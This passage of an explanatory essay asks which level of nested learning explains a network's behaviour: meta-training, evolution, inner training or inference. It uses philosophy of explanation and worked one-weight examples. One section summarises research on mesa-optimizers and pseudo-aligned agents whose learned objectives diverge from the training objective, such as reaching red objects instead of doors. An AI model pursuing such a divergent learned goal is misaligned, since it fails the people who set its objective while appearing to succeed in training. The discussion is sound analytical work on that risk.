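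The view works best in cases like these, where the task is simple enough for someone to calculate the optimum and the network comes close to it. Neither condition is guaranteed. When the code changed from sequence to sequence, Feder and Urbanke's two-layer transformers did slightly worse than a predictor that ignores the paired structure, even after 1,024 symbols. Only eight-layer transformers with more training came close to the Bayesian result. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) likewise reports that the gap generally shrinks with more training prompts and longer contexts.

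*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) describes a task on which a standard memory-based agent settled on an inferior strategy. Of the task's eleven levers, one of the first ten gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh gave at most 1, but the exact amount revealed which lever gave 5. The agent learned to pull the eleventh lever first, but then did not consistently use the information. A second agent, also trained to predict upcoming observations and rewards, learned the best strategy. The tasks and the reward were the same for both agents, so they could not by themselves explain the difference, though a defender of the view can count the extra prediction loss as part of the meta-objective.

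In other experiments, networks depart from the optimum systematically. Suppose researchers train a transformer only on a limited number of tasks drawn from a broad population. The best predictor for that training distribution is a memorizing one, which allows only for the training tasks, whereas a generalizing predictor allows for any task in the population. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) reproduces two earlier findings. As the number of training tasks grows, transformers shift toward generalizing, although memorizing is still optimal for the tasks they train on. At intermediate numbers, such as 32 regression tasks, a transformer first comes close to generalizing and then moves toward memorizing during training. The training distribution stays the same throughout such a run, so it cannot explain the change. An explanation by the outermost process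 has to include how long that process ran and what kind of network it adjusted.

### Evolution as meta-training

Grimmer argues in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground* that natural selection has an objective, the logarithm of fitness, even though nobody wrote it down. If this is right, the outermost process might explain animal learning much as it explains a meta-trained network.

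Let φ now stand for an organism's genotype, treated as a list of continuous numbers. Suppose that a population's genotypes form a bell curve with mean m and variance σ². Selection multiplies the number of individuals at each φ by their fitness F(φ). If log F is close to a straight line with slope s across the population, then F is proportional to e^(sφ). Multiplying a bell curve by e^(sφ) gives another bell curve with the same variance and a mean of m + σ²s. The mean has moved uphill on log fitness:

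m_new = m + σ²∇log F(m) + ξ.

The variance σ² acts as the learning rate, since selection can move a varied population further than a uniform one. Mutation adds variance in every generation, and the approximation would fail if the population spread too far. Grimmer therefore follows a lineage, a randomly chosen part of the population, and this random choice contributes the noise ξ. The environment can also change between generations, so each step may follow the slope of a different landscape. In machine learning, this procedure is called noisy stochastic gradient ascent. Many such lineages, weighted by fitness, together reproduce the whole population's evolution.

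To find the shape of the landscape, Grimmer imagines young birds that face N predator attacks before they can breed. A bird that fails to identify the predator dies with probability ε. If fₙ is its probability of failing at attack n, its chance of surviving childhood is the product of the factors (1 − εfₙ). Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log F = Σₙ log(1 − εfₙ).

With ε = 0.1, a bird that fails the first two of ten attacks and then always succeeds has an 81% chance of surviving. One that fails the first eight has a 43% chance. Both end up equally skilled, but selection favors the fast learner because each failure is dangerous.

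The sum has the same form as the meta-objective in MAML++. MAML, or model-agnostic meta-learning, adjusts a network's starting weights so that it performs well after some steps of inner training. MAML++ adds up performance over all the steps. Engineers introduced this sum to stabilize training, and Andrychowicz and colleagues had also summed the losses of the whole run for a practical reason, whereas in Grimmer's model the sum follows from the risk of death.

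The result depends on many assumptions. The organisms reproduce asexually, and mutations follow a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. The population must be narrow enough for the approximation to log fitness to hold. The network's architecture does not evolve. Every failure is equally dangerous, the whole flock faces the same attacks, and the survivors breed once, at the end, each with the same expected number of offspring. Some of these assumptions can change without ruining the argument. For instance, if birds can breed after every attack, early failures count for more because they put more future offspring at risk, and the result is a weighted version of the same sum.

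Grimmer's larger subject is the dispute between nativism, which holds that much of the mind's structure is innate, and empiricism, which emphasizes general-purpose learning from experience. Grimmer objects that standard training builds in an empiricist answer, because engineers start from random weights and apply a learning algorithm they wrote. In the evolutionary model, genes determine both the starting weights and the learning algorithm, and the slope of log fitness has one term for each. Changes to the starting weights could supply innate abilities such as edge detection. Changes to the learning algorithm could also be nativist, for instance by protecting innate connections from being overwritten, or they could be empiricist, by improving learning in many domains.

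The fitness landscape determines which changes spread. A stable environment may favor ready-made responses, just as meta-training on tasks that hardly vary can produce a network that does no learning. Learning is more valuable in a changing environment. Grimmer leaves the simulations to future work, so the model can be used to compare nativism and empiricism but doesn't yet support either. The model also gives the direction in which a lineage moves, but it doesn't guarantee that the lineage reaches the top of the landscape.

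### Purposes passed from maker to product

Histories of selection also help to explain what counts as a mistake. A network's weights explain why it classifies a 7 as a 1, but the calculation works no differently when it classifies the 7 correctly. Calling the output an error requires a standard that the network has failed to meet.

The philosopher Ruth Millikan proposed a historical standard for function in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). Roughly, an item's proper function is whatever its ancestors did that explains why later items of that kind exist. Hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped blood, not because they made a thumping sound, so their function is to pump. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has that function, so we can say it malfunctions.

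A new kind of device has no ancestors that did its job, but Millikan argues that it can derive a function from the device that made it. In her example, a chameleon's color-changing mechanism has the function of matching the animal's skin to whatever it is sitting on. If the chameleon sits on a surface that no chameleon has met before, the mechanism may produce an entirely new skin pattern. That pattern still has the function of matching the surface, because the mechanism that produced it has the function of producing a match.

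A learned optimizer can be compared to the chameleon's mechanism. Its φ has its current value because earlier versions produced networks with low loss. If its function is to lower whatever loss an engineer supplies, then a network that it trains on a new task has the derived function of doing that task, even if no earlier network did it. The same reasoning applies at inference. When a language model learns an invented word from its prompt, the temporary state that stores the word's meaning derives its function from the network that produced it.

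This application stretches Millikan's theory in one respect, since the theory is about things that get copied. Evolution strategies resemble natural selection because they try variants of φ and move toward the better ones, but differentiating through an unroll compares no variants. A defender could make the weaker claim that φ has its present value because of the results of its earlier values, which is true of both methods.

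It is also unclear how broadly to describe the function, because the history of Moudgil and colleagues' optimizer fits both "lower the loss" and "lower the loss of image classifiers". They used the optimizer to train a language model, and only the broader description gives that model a function derived from meta-training. The engineers' intentions could still give the model a purpose, but that purpose would not come from meta-training.

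### Does selection explain the individual?

The philosopher Elliott Sober argued in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) that natural selection explains why a population contains a trait, but not why any individual has it. If a classroom admits only children who can read at a certain level, the admission test explains why everyone in the room can read, but not why a particular child can, which is due to that child's upbringing and lessons. In the same way, selection explains why the surviving animals have thick fur, but each animal has thick fur because of its genes and development. Applied to meta-learning, the objection would be that meta-training explains why engineers have good optimizers, but not why a given optimizer, or a network trained with it, works as it does.

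Karen Neander replied in papers from 1988 and 1995 that the classroom example leaves out cumulative selection. A complex trait needs many changes that build on one another. When selection spreads an early change through the population, the next useful change is more likely to arise in an individual that already has the first. Selection thus affects which new combinations appear, as well as which ones survive. Sober defended his position in a 1995 reply, and philosophers still disagree, partly over whether an animal with different ancestors would have been the same animal.

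Sober's classroom does describe some steps in machine learning. Andrychowicz and colleagues picked a learning rate for Adam by random search. The search explains why they used that rate, but a random draw had set its value before anyone tested it. In meta-training, by contrast, the results of earlier runs produce new values instead of filtering a list of existing ones. In the one-weight model, the step size η went from 0 to 0.25 and then to 0.325, and each new value was calculated from how well the previous one had done. This makes Neander's reply stronger for gradient-based meta-training than for biology, where mutations do not arise because they would be useful.

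A network trained with the finished rule never took part in the selection, but the rule's φ affected every step of its training. In the one-weight model, a different η would have led to a different final weight. The puzzle about ancestors is also less troubling here, because an engineer can repeat the run with the same data and starting weight and change only η. Meta-training therefore explains the individual network, but only in part, because the final weights also depend on the data and starting point of that run.

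### When the levels have different objectives

Even if selection explains individuals, the objective used to select them may be a poor guide to their behavior. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) develops this point for trained networks. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possibilities for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because its designer did the searching, not the cap.

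Gradient descent searches through possible weights, and Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer. If it produces a network that also searches, say by comparing plans, that network is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"). A meta-optimizer is one level further out, and its task is to produce a good base optimizer. When a network is trained with a learned optimizer, meta-training is the meta-optimizer and the learned rule is the base optimizer. The network is a mesa-optimizer only if it searches during inference, and many trained networks, including ordinary image classifiers, probably do not.

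The programmers specify the base objective, but training produces the mesa-objective, and the two can differ. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. In those mazes, "reach a door" and "reach something red" lead to the same behavior. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that had learned to reach something red would skillfully go to the wrong place. They call such an agent pseudo-aligned, because its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not everywhere. They compare it to people who decide not to have children, although evolution favored reproduction, but caution that the analogy with evolution would not hold up under close scrutiny.

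Meta-training adds another place where objectives can differ. Metz and colleagues deliberately gave the two levels different objectives by using separate data for inner gradients and for scoring, to reward networks that do well on new data. The meta-objective therefore need not match the loss in the inner run, and the network may acquire a goal that matches neither.

The forum post *Alignment Problems All the Way Down* argues that a mesa-optimizer might create an optimizer of its own, whose objective could differ again. In the post's example, the training mazes always have their exit at position (10, 10), so an agent learns to go to that position instead of to the exit. While running, it devises a route-finding procedure with another slightly different goal, maximizing the distance from the starting corner. The post suggests that such divergence is most likely at middling competence, when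 a system can build another optimizer but cannot control it, and concludes that developers should avoid mesa-optimizers altogether. In a note added in 2023, the author called the post "pretty confused and confusing" and wrote that avoiding mesa-optimizers no longer seemed a coherent aim and sounded like never building powerful AI. The note gives no specific reason why objectives could not diverge at several levels, but the post had supported that possibility only with imagined cases.

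Defenders of the outermost process can reply that their explanation includes the task distribution as well as the objective. The agent may go after red things because every door in its training was red. Feder and Urbanke likewise used a transformer's training distribution to predict its errors on scrambled symbols. But every scrambled sequence was possible in training, though often very unlikely, so exactly one response to each was best under log loss. Blue doors never occurred in the training mazes, so the reward there is equally compatible with an agent that looks for doors and one that looks for red things. Finding out which goal an agent has requires testing it in a maze with blue doors or examining its weights.

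## The view that the answer depends on the comparison being made

Testing the agent in a maze with blue doors would be a comparison in which the experimenter keeps the agent's weights fixed, changes the color of the doors, and sees whether the agent still goes to them. Some philosophers think that explanation in general depends on comparisons like this. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else, and a cause that answers one such question may not answer another. On this view, we have to specify what we are comparing a behavior with before we can say which level explains it.

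Lipton uses the example of a famine in India in *Making a Difference*. A drought may explain why India had a famine that year rather than in other years, while the government's failure to store enough food may explain why India, rather than some other country, had one. Lipton calls the alternative in each comparison the foil, and holds that an explanation should cite a cause of the event that has no counterpart in the foil. For instance, Smith's untreated syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, a late complication of the disease, but only if Jones did not have syphilis.

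The philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who also treats explanations as answers to contrastive questions, adds that the context determines what kind of cause the questioner wants. If a father asks why the porch light is on, he normally wants to hear that guests are coming, and a son who tells him that the switch is closed is being impudent. But if they are rewiring the house, the father may be asking about the switch.

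James Woodward's interventionist account gives a test for whether a factor made the difference. It builds on the idea, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* calls commonsensical, that if C causes E, then changing C in the right way should change E. On this account, a level of nested learning explains why one outcome occurred rather than another if changing that level while holding the rest fixed would have produced the other outcome.

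To find out what difference meta-training made, "the rest" that an experimenter holds fixed should include only what meta-training does not affect, such as the inner dataset and the starting weights. The network's final weights must be free to change. Holding them fixed would keep the output the same however meta-training changed, which is the screening-off result again, and would rule out every cause that works through an intermediate step. Lee and colleagues' test in Chicken roughly fits this design. The opponent was the same and the meta-training game differed, so that game explains why one agent yielded rather than crashed.

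### Four final weights

In the one-weight model, the weight starts at 1 and ends at 1 − ηa, where a is the steepness of the inner task and η is the step size learned in meta-training. Two meta-training sets and two inner tasks give four final weights.

| Meta-training tasks | Step size η | Final weight when a = 1 | Final weight when a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 and a = 3, equally often | 5/14 | 0.643 | −0.071 |
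| a = 1 only | 1 | 0 | −2 |

The inner task explains why the weight is 0.643 rather than −0.071, because the task had a = 1 instead of a = 3 and both runs used the same step size. Meta-training explains why the weight is 0.643 rather than 0, as in another run on the same task, because steep tasks in the meta-training set held the step size down. The model's output may be 1.29 rather than 0.64 because the input was 2 rather than 1, which concerns inference alone.

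The foil has to be a whole run, not just a number. An inner task with a = 2.8 would also have brought the weight to 0, with no change to meta-training. So "Why 0.643 rather than 0?" has two good answers until the questioner says which other run they mean.

Some comparisons involve both levels. The run that ended at −2 differed from the run that ended at 0.643 in both inner task and meta-training. Changing only the task moves the weight by −0.714, and changing only the meta-training moves it by −0.643. These add up to −1.357, but changing both moves the weight by −2.643. The remaining −1.286 appears only when both change, because the weight's movement is a product of η and a, so the same change in η moves the weight three times as far on the steeper task.

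Making the changes one at a time divides the total movement between them, but the shares depend on the order, and neither order is more correct. The task accounts for 27% of the movement if it changes first and 76% if it changes second, and meta-training accounts for the rest.

Changing the scale can make the interaction disappear. The steeper task triples the distance the weight travels from its starting point, and the change of meta-training multiplies that distance by 2.8, so the two effects add exactly on a logarithmic scale. On that scale the task has a definite share of the combined effect, about 52%, but only for this pair of changes. The model's output depends on the weight itself, not on the logarithm of the distance, so an explanation of the output still has to account for the interaction.

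### Lewontin's warning about variance

Geneticists had the same difficulty when they tried to divide human traits between genes and environment. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, compares this to two people building a wall. If both lay bricks, counting each person's bricks fairly measures their contributions. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick cannot show who contributed more.

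Analysis of variance seems to avoid the problem by looking at differences within a population. It splits an individual's deviation from the average into parts:

Y − μ = (G − μ) + (E − μ) + GE + e.

Y is the individual's trait, say height, and μ is the population average. G is the average for everyone with the same genes, E is the average for everyone in the same environment, GE is the interaction, and e is leftover variation such as measurement error. Lewontin objects that G and E are averages over the genes and environments the population happens to contain. If the population changes, the split between G and E can change, even though genes and environments still affect each individual exactly as before.

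The four final weights show how large this effect can be. If the four combinations are equally common, the inner task accounts for 47% of the variance in the final weight, meta-training for 42%, and the interaction for 11%. Replacing the rule trained on a = 1 alone with one trained on a = 3 alone, whose step size is 1/3, reduces meta-training's share to less than half a percent and raises the task's share above 99%. The model works as it did before, but the shares change because the new step size is close to the other rule's, 5/14.

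A source's share of the variance also doesn't predict what would happen if that source were held constant. Lewontin shows that holding genes or environment constant can increase the total variance. The original four weights have a variance of 0.98, but using only the rule with η = 1 raises it to 1, because that rule is more sensitive to differences between tasks.

Lewontin recommends studying the norm of reaction, which gives the trait for every combination of genes and environment. For the one-weight model, a formula does this. If p is the share of steep tasks in meta-training, the final weight is

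w = 1 − a(1 + 8p)/(1 + 26p).

This covers every comparison between meta-training mixtures and inner tasks. For an inner task with a = 1, the first few steep tasks in the mixture change the weight much more than later ones do. Increasing p from 0 to 0.1 moves the weight from 0 to 0.5, while increasing it from 0.1 to 1 moves the weight only to 0.667.

The warning applies except when the effects of genes and environment simply add. The difference between two genotypes is then the same in every environment, and analysis of variance describes the causes correctly. But Lewontin thinks researchers often assume additivity without evidence. In fruit-fly data from 1944, temperature affected the survival of larvae with different chromosomes so differently that many of the curves crossed.

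Biologists have also meant two things by interaction, according to *R. A. Fisher, Lancelot Hogben, and the origin(s) of genotype-environment interaction* (2008). Fisher, who created the analysis of variance, used a statistical concept for dividing up a population's variation, whereas Hogben's concept concerned development. In the one-weight model, the leftover −1.286 is interaction in Fisher's sense. The multiplication of η by a that produces this leftover is closer to interaction in Hogben's sense.

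### A crossed experiment

Lewontin points out that we cannot measure norms of reaction for complex human traits, because we cannot try the same genotype in many environments. Lipton describes a similar limit on everyday explanation. People would like to know how Smith's own history would have differed without the disease, and they look at Jones as a substitute. Engineers are better placed because they can train the same starting network again and change one thing.

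A suitable experiment would cross the levels. Researchers would choose several meta-training sets, produce rules from each, and use every rule to train a network on each of several inner datasets. With four meta-training sets and three random seeds for each, they would have 12 rules. If meta-training cost as little as it did for Moudgil and colleagues, this would take 54 GPU-hours. Training with each rule on four datasets, with three further seeds, would then require 144 inner runs. They would test all the finished networks on the same inputs and fit

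score = average + R + D + RD + noise,

where R is the effect of the meta-training set, D is the effect of the inner dataset, and RD is their interaction. R is the average score for one meta-training set, over all datasets and seeds, minus the overall average. RD is what remains of the average for one combination after subtracting the overall average and both main effects. A large RD would mean that the effect of meta-training depends on what the network later learns from.

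Repeating meta-training with different seeds shows how much scores vary by chance. If three rules from the same meta-training set differ as much as rules from different sets, the experiment has not shown that the choice of set matters. The inner seeds should also match across rules, so that each rule trains a network with the same starting weights on the same examples in the same order.

Tuning could hide the effect of meta-training. If researchers chose an overall step size by trial, as Moudgil and colleagues did, and did this separately for each combination in the one-weight model, all four final weights would be zero. They should therefore either fix such settings in advance or count the tuning as part of inner training.

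A main effect would show that a meta-training set mattered, but not which of its features did. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, makes a related criticism of Lewontin, that his examples do not clearly separate effects from measurable factors. R is an effect, expressed in units of the score. The share of steep tasks is a measurable factor, and researchers have to vary it deliberately to learn its influence. As with Lewontin's populations, the percentages from the crossed experiment apply only to the sets and datasets in it, not to meta-learning in general.

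### The influence of a single meta-training task

Meta-training may use thousands of tasks, and repeating it without each one would be very expensive. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Mitsuka, Golestan and colleagues (2025), in *TLXML*, extended them from ordinary training to meta-learning. Let Lⱼ(φ) be the loss on task j after inner training, and let K be the number of tasks. Their method gives task j a little extra weight ε in the average loss and calculates how the best φ would move:

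dφ/dε = −(1/K) H⁻¹ ∇Lⱼ(φ).

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. The more sharply it curves, the less φ moves. The chain rule then carries the change through inner training to a new test task:

change in test loss = (slope of test loss in θ) × (change in θ per change in φ) × dφ/dε.

Setting ε to −1 estimates the effect of removing the task. Suppose the one-weight model has 200 meta-training tasks, half with a = 1 and half with a = 3. At η = 5/14, H is 14 and the slope of the loss for a task with a = 3 is 9/14, so dη/dε is −(1/200)(1/14)(9/14), or about −0.00023. Removing one such task should raise η by 0.00023 and lower the final weight for a = 1 by the same amount. Solving the problem again without that task gives almost exactly this result.

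But the estimate fails for large changes. Adding up the influences of all 100 steep tasks predicts that removing them would raise η from 0.357 to 0.380, but it would actually rise to 1. Influence functions compare the actual meta-training with a slightly different one and can badly underestimate what a whole class of tasks contributed.

For real networks, H is the main obstacle. With p weights and q meta-parameters, the computation it requires grows as pq². Mitsuka and colleagues reduce this to pq with a Gauss-Newton approximation, which leaves out terms involving second derivatives of the network's outputs. The loss is flat in some directions, so H has no inverse, and they use a pseudo-inverse, which ignores those directions.

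The pseudo-inverse made a clear difference in one of their tests. They used MAML, which meta-trains starting weights, on 128 image tasks until the network had memorized them. They then tested it on the same tasks and expected each task to rank as its own strongest influence, at position 0. With the ordinary inverse, the average position was 12.6. The loss had 92 directions that curved downward, which should not happen at a minimum. When they used the pseudo-inverse to discard those directions, every task ranked first.

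Larger networks gave noisier results. Mitsuka and colleagues replaced the images in 1,024 of 8,192 meta-training tasks with random noise and checked whether the real tasks had higher average influence scores than the noise tasks. Depending on the method and dataset, they did for an average of 81 to 96 of 128 test tasks, compared with 64 expected by chance. Such scores can reveal a tendency across many tests, but they are weak evidence about any one prediction.

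Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Data Influence in Meta Learning*, estimated the result of retraining a MAML model without some of its tasks, then compared the estimate with actual retraining. On a handwriting dataset, the retrained model reached 79.1% accuracy and the estimated model reached 78.0%, in about a fifth of the time. A shortcut that ignored how meta-parameters affect the weights learned in inner training reached only 54.2%, so an accurate estimate has to account for influence through both levels. Similar accuracy does not prove that the estimated and retrained models give the same answers. Ren and colleagues also estimate the influence of single examples, by calculating how an example changes the weights for its own task and then how that changes the meta-parameters.

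Learned optimizers would be a harder case. Both groups worked with methods that adapt quickly to small tasks. Mitsuka and colleagues list as a limitation their assumption that meta-training has reached a minimum, and the truncated meta-training studied by Metz and colleagues moved away from the best value. The formula also requires the derivative of the final weights with respect to φ, which can explode over a long inner run.

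### Whether explanation depends on our interests

Critics may object that this view makes explanation depend on what people care about. Van Fraassen accepts much of this. He holds that an omniscient being with no interests would have no why-questions, and so no explanations, although it would have all the information needed to answer ours. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon replied in 1987 that, without stricter limits on what counts as relevant, his theory lets almost anything explain almost anything.

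Lipton's famine example suggests that interests determine which question a person asks but do not affect the answer. A farmer who blames the drought and an official who blames the lack of reserves are asking different questions, and both can be right. Anyone who changes the inner task from a = 1 to a = 3 and keeps the mixed meta-training will get a final weight of −0.071, whatever their interests. Van Fraassen also lets context choose only among factors that science already counts as relevant.

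This answers the charge that anything goes, but a selectively chosen comparison can still mislead. Someone who wanted to play down meta-training could compare the mixed rule only with the rule trained on steep tasks and truthfully report that meta-training accounts for less than half a percent of the variance. The best protection is to report many comparisons, as in a norm of reaction. People who want to know which level matters most, without specifying a comparison, will remain dissatisfied, because on this view their question is incomplete.

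### How much detail a cause should include

Even with a fixed comparison, several causes may pass the interventionist test. Changing the meta-training set would have changed the output, and so would changing the weights directly. A principle of proportionality might help to choose between them. Yablo says in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* that a cause should include enough for its effect and nothing unnecessary. In his terms, x screens off y from an effect if the effect would still have occurred had x occurred without y. A cause must not be screened off by a less specific state that it includes, and it must screen off any more specific state that includes it. If a person in pain would still have winced had a different brain state produced the pain, the pain is a better candidate for the cause of the wince than the exact brain state.

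*Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* connects the principle of proportionality with Woodward's account and with causal feature learning, a machine-learning approach to constructing the variables of a causal model. In the one-weight model, proportionality helps decide how precisely to describe meta-training. The fact that at least a tenth of the meta-training tasks were steep is enough to explain why the final weight for a = 1 is at least 0.5 rather than 0, but explaining why it is 0.643 rather than 0.5 requires the exact share of steep tasks.

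Proportionality is less useful for choosing between levels, because it compares more and less specific versions of the same state, whereas meta-training and the final weights are successive stages. Yablo considers a stronger principle, that no other candidate may screen off a cause, but rejects it as absurd. An intermediate step screens off every cause that works through it, so the stronger principle would leave only causes simultaneous with their effects. Meta-training can therefore still be a cause even though the weights screen it off.

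The principle weakens one argument for the outermost process, which is that ten networks may behave alike although their weights differ, so the tasks and score they share seem to explain the behavior better. A defender of the finished mechanism doesn't have to cite the exact weights. For a coin-predicting network, it may be enough that its memory tracks how many heads and tails it has received, however the weights do this.

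That answer works only if the networks have more in common than their outputs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Michael Strevens imposes a similar condition. On his account, an explanation of a broken window should leave out details that affected only how it broke, but it should not treat a rock and a sonic boom as the same cause, because they are physically too different. Mikulik and colleagues translated their networks' memory states into those of a Bayesian predictor, which suggests that the networks shared an internal organization. If networks pass such a test, their shared organization explains their similar behavior at least as well as their shared training does, though the training still explains why all ten acquired that organization.

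## The view that all the levels are one kind of process

Comparing levels assumes that we can tell them apart. The crossed experiment, for example, treats meta-training and inner training as separate factors. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) question that assumption in *Nested Learning*. They describe a model, its optimizer and its training as one system of connected memories, each of which compresses its own stream of data. In their account, the memories differ mainly in what they take in, what objective they follow and how often they change, and the model's output depends on the whole system. If they are right, the boundaries between inference, inner training and meta-training are partly a matter of convention, and so is the choice of which level explains a behavior.

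### Ordering levels by speed

Behrouz and colleagues take one update on one data point as the unit of time. A component's update frequency is the number of times it changes per unit of time. If each token (a word or piece of a word) that a language model reads counts as a data point, a memory that changes at every token has a frequency of 1, a block of weights that changes every 1,000 tokens has a frequency of 0.001, and a frozen weight has a frequency of 0.

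Component A is faster than component B if A has the higher frequency. A is also faster if the two frequencies are equal but computing B's new state requires A's new state. Components with equal frequencies and no such dependence share a level. The slowest components occupy the highest level. In an ordinary language model, this level is pre-training, the long initial training on general text.

### Momentum and attention as memories

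Engineers usually see momentum, the running average of gradients, as part of the training formula. Behrouz and colleagues treat it as a small learner inside the run. Let m be the momentum and g the current gradient, and give m a loss of its own, −mg, which is low when m is large and points the same way as g. The slope of this loss with respect to m is −g, so a gradient step of size η gives

m ← m + ηg,

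which is momentum without any fading. A penalty on large values of m adds the fading. With the loss −mg + 0.05m² and a step size of 1, the update is m ← 0.9m + g, the same rule as in the earlier run that went from w = 1 to 0.486 in three steps. The gradients in that run were 1, 0.9 and 0.72, and the momentum ended at 2.34. It had compressed three gradients into one number, from which nobody could recover all three.

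Momentum and the weight both change once per step, so frequency alone does not order them. Momentum counts as the faster, inner level because the new weight depends on the new momentum. In this account, gradient descent with momentum therefore has two levels, and plain gradient descent has one. Behrouz and colleagues also use the idea to criticize momentum. With the usual fading factor of 0.9, roughly the last 43 gradients make up 99% of the momentum term, so a model that must learn many tasks in sequence soon loses information about the directions that mattered for the early ones.

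Their other main case concerns inference. Attention is the part of a transformer that lets it use earlier tokens, and linear attention is a cheaper version that stores them in a single grid of numbers, M. For each token, trained weights called projections produce a key k, a value v and a query q, each of them a list of numbers. The network then computes

M ← M + vkᵀ
y = Mq,

where vkᵀ is the grid of all products of a number in v with a number in k. To see this as learning, take the loss −(Mk)·v, which is low when the memory answers the key with something that points the same way as the value. Its slope with respect to M is −vkᵀ, so a gradient step of size 1 adds vkᵀ, exactly as the formula does. The projections stay fixed during inference, but the network takes one gradient step on M for every token it reads.

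For example, suppose the values are single numbers. A first token with key (1, 0) and value 3 changes an empty memory to (3, 0). A second token with key (0, 1) and value 5 changes it to (3, 5), and the query (1, 0) returns 3. If the second key had been (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with the first, the memory would be (6, 4) and the same query would return 6 instead of 3. Like momentum, this memory loses detail as it compresses.

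These derivations are correct, but they prove less than they seem to, because the same algebra applies to any running total. Adding a number u to a total is a gradient step on the loss −(total × u), so a bank balance would also count as learning its deposits. Behrouz and colleagues partly allow for this by defining memory as any update that an input causes in the network, and learning as the acquisition of useful memory. Momentum and linear attention easily count as memories, but they learn only if what they store is useful, which can't be determined from the algebra.

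### Pre-training as in-context learning

The same algebra applies to ordinary training. When gradient descent trains a layer of weights W on an input x, the update is

W ← W − ηuxᵀ,

where u is the slope of the loss with respect to the layer's output, a measure of its error. This has the form of the attention update, with the input as the key and the scaled error, with its sign reversed, as the value. Behrouz and colleagues point out one important difference. In linear attention the values don't depend on the memory M, but here the error depends on W, so the layer helps to generate its own targets.

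They conclude that pre-training is a form of in-context learning in which the context is the entire training set. On this view, a standard transformer has two extreme speeds. Its attention adapts to every token, while its other weights never change after training. Training and use are separate only because nothing passes from the fast level back to the slow one. In-context learning then follows directly from having more than one level, although they add that it works well only if the slow level is well trained.

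This conclusion follows partly from defining "in-context learning" as any adaptation to a context. In the usual sense of the term, pre-training is not in-context learning, because it changes the weights.

Behrouz and colleagues tested the approach as a way of designing models by building a network called Hope. It combines a fast memory, which generates its own learning targets and adjusts its own learning rate and rate of forgetting, with a chain of weight blocks that change at different intervals, so that a slower block may retain what a faster one forgets. With 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion training tokens, Hope averaged 58.0% on eight language and common-sense tests, compared with 53.4% for a transformer. Removing the chain of slower blocks lowered common-sense accuracy by 0.8 percentage points.

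In another experiment, models had to learn two languages from their input, Manchu and then Kalamang, and translate both into English. Ordinary in-context learning got much worse when the languages came one after the other. A version of Hope with three added memory levels almost recovered the scores that ordinary in-context learning had reached on each language alone. But transformers remained better at recalling details from short inputs, scoring 67.3 on one such test compared with 41.9 for Hope. Behrouz and colleagues write that their results do not solve catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old knowledge during new learning.

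These experiments support using several update speeds in one model. They are weaker evidence that all the levels are the same kind of process, since a system could also benefit from combining different kinds.

### Weights that could have been activations

Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022) make a more general argument in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*. A self-referential network can rewrite all of its own numbers, including its weights. A memory network has fixed weights θ and a changing memory h. They prove that for any self-referential network, some memory network gives the same outputs for every sequence of inputs. The memory network stores the self-referential network's weights in h, and its fixed weights carry out that network's computation, including the rewriting.

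In a variant of the one-weight model, a network returns wx for an input x and then changes its weight by w ← w − ηx²w, a gradient step toward an output of zero. With w = 1 and η = 5/14, an input of 1 changes the weight to 9/14, and an input of 2 then returns about 1.29. A second network never changes its weights but keeps a number h in memory, returns hx and then computes h ← h − ηx²h. If h starts at the same value as w, the two networks give the same answers to every sequence of inputs. An engineer would say that the first network trained its weight and that the second adapted in context.

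The simulation needs a lot of memory. A fully connected layer of 1,000 units has 1,000 activations but a million weights, all of which the memory network would have to store. Kirsch and Schmidhuber limit their claim to what the networks can represent, since one design may still be easier to train than the other. Both kinds of network also need suitable starting values. These have to come from some outer process, except under a selection method that Kirsch and Schmidhuber propose for doing without a meta-optimizer.

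So whether a changing number counts as a weight or an activation depends partly on how someone describes or builds the network. But relabeling w as h preserves the direction of influence, which matters for explanation. In both versions of the example, η affects the changing number, and the changing number never affects η.

### Evolved networks that learn new tasks

Miconi (2023), in *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning*, built a system with three nested loops. In each of the simple tasks, a network of about 70 neurons received two binary signals in succession and had to give a binary response, so it had to remember the first signal until the second arrived.

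| Loop | What one pass covers | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Episode | One trial with two signals, a response and a reward | Neural activity |
| Task | A lifetime of 400 trials on one task | Plastic connections |
| Evolution | 1,000 generations of 500 networks | Inherited weights and the plasticity of each connection |

During a lifetime, the effective strength of a connection was W + ΠP, where W was its inherited weight, Π its inherited plasticity and P a learned part that started at zero. A reward-dependent rule changed P after each trial. Evolution strategies adjusted W and Π according to the average error in the last 100 trials, when a good learner should have mastered its task.

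There are 16 ways to assign a binary response to two binary signals. Miconi withheld the hardest task, reporting whether the signals match, and its inverse, reporting whether they differ. Networks learned very little before evolution, but after evolving on the other 14 tasks, they could learn the withheld task within a lifetime from signals and rewards alone. Miconi writes that "one level's innateness is another level's learning", a point he credits to Wang. W and Π are innate within a single lifetime but were acquired over many generations of evolution. Similarly, a learned optimizer's φ is fixed during the inner run but learned in meta-training.

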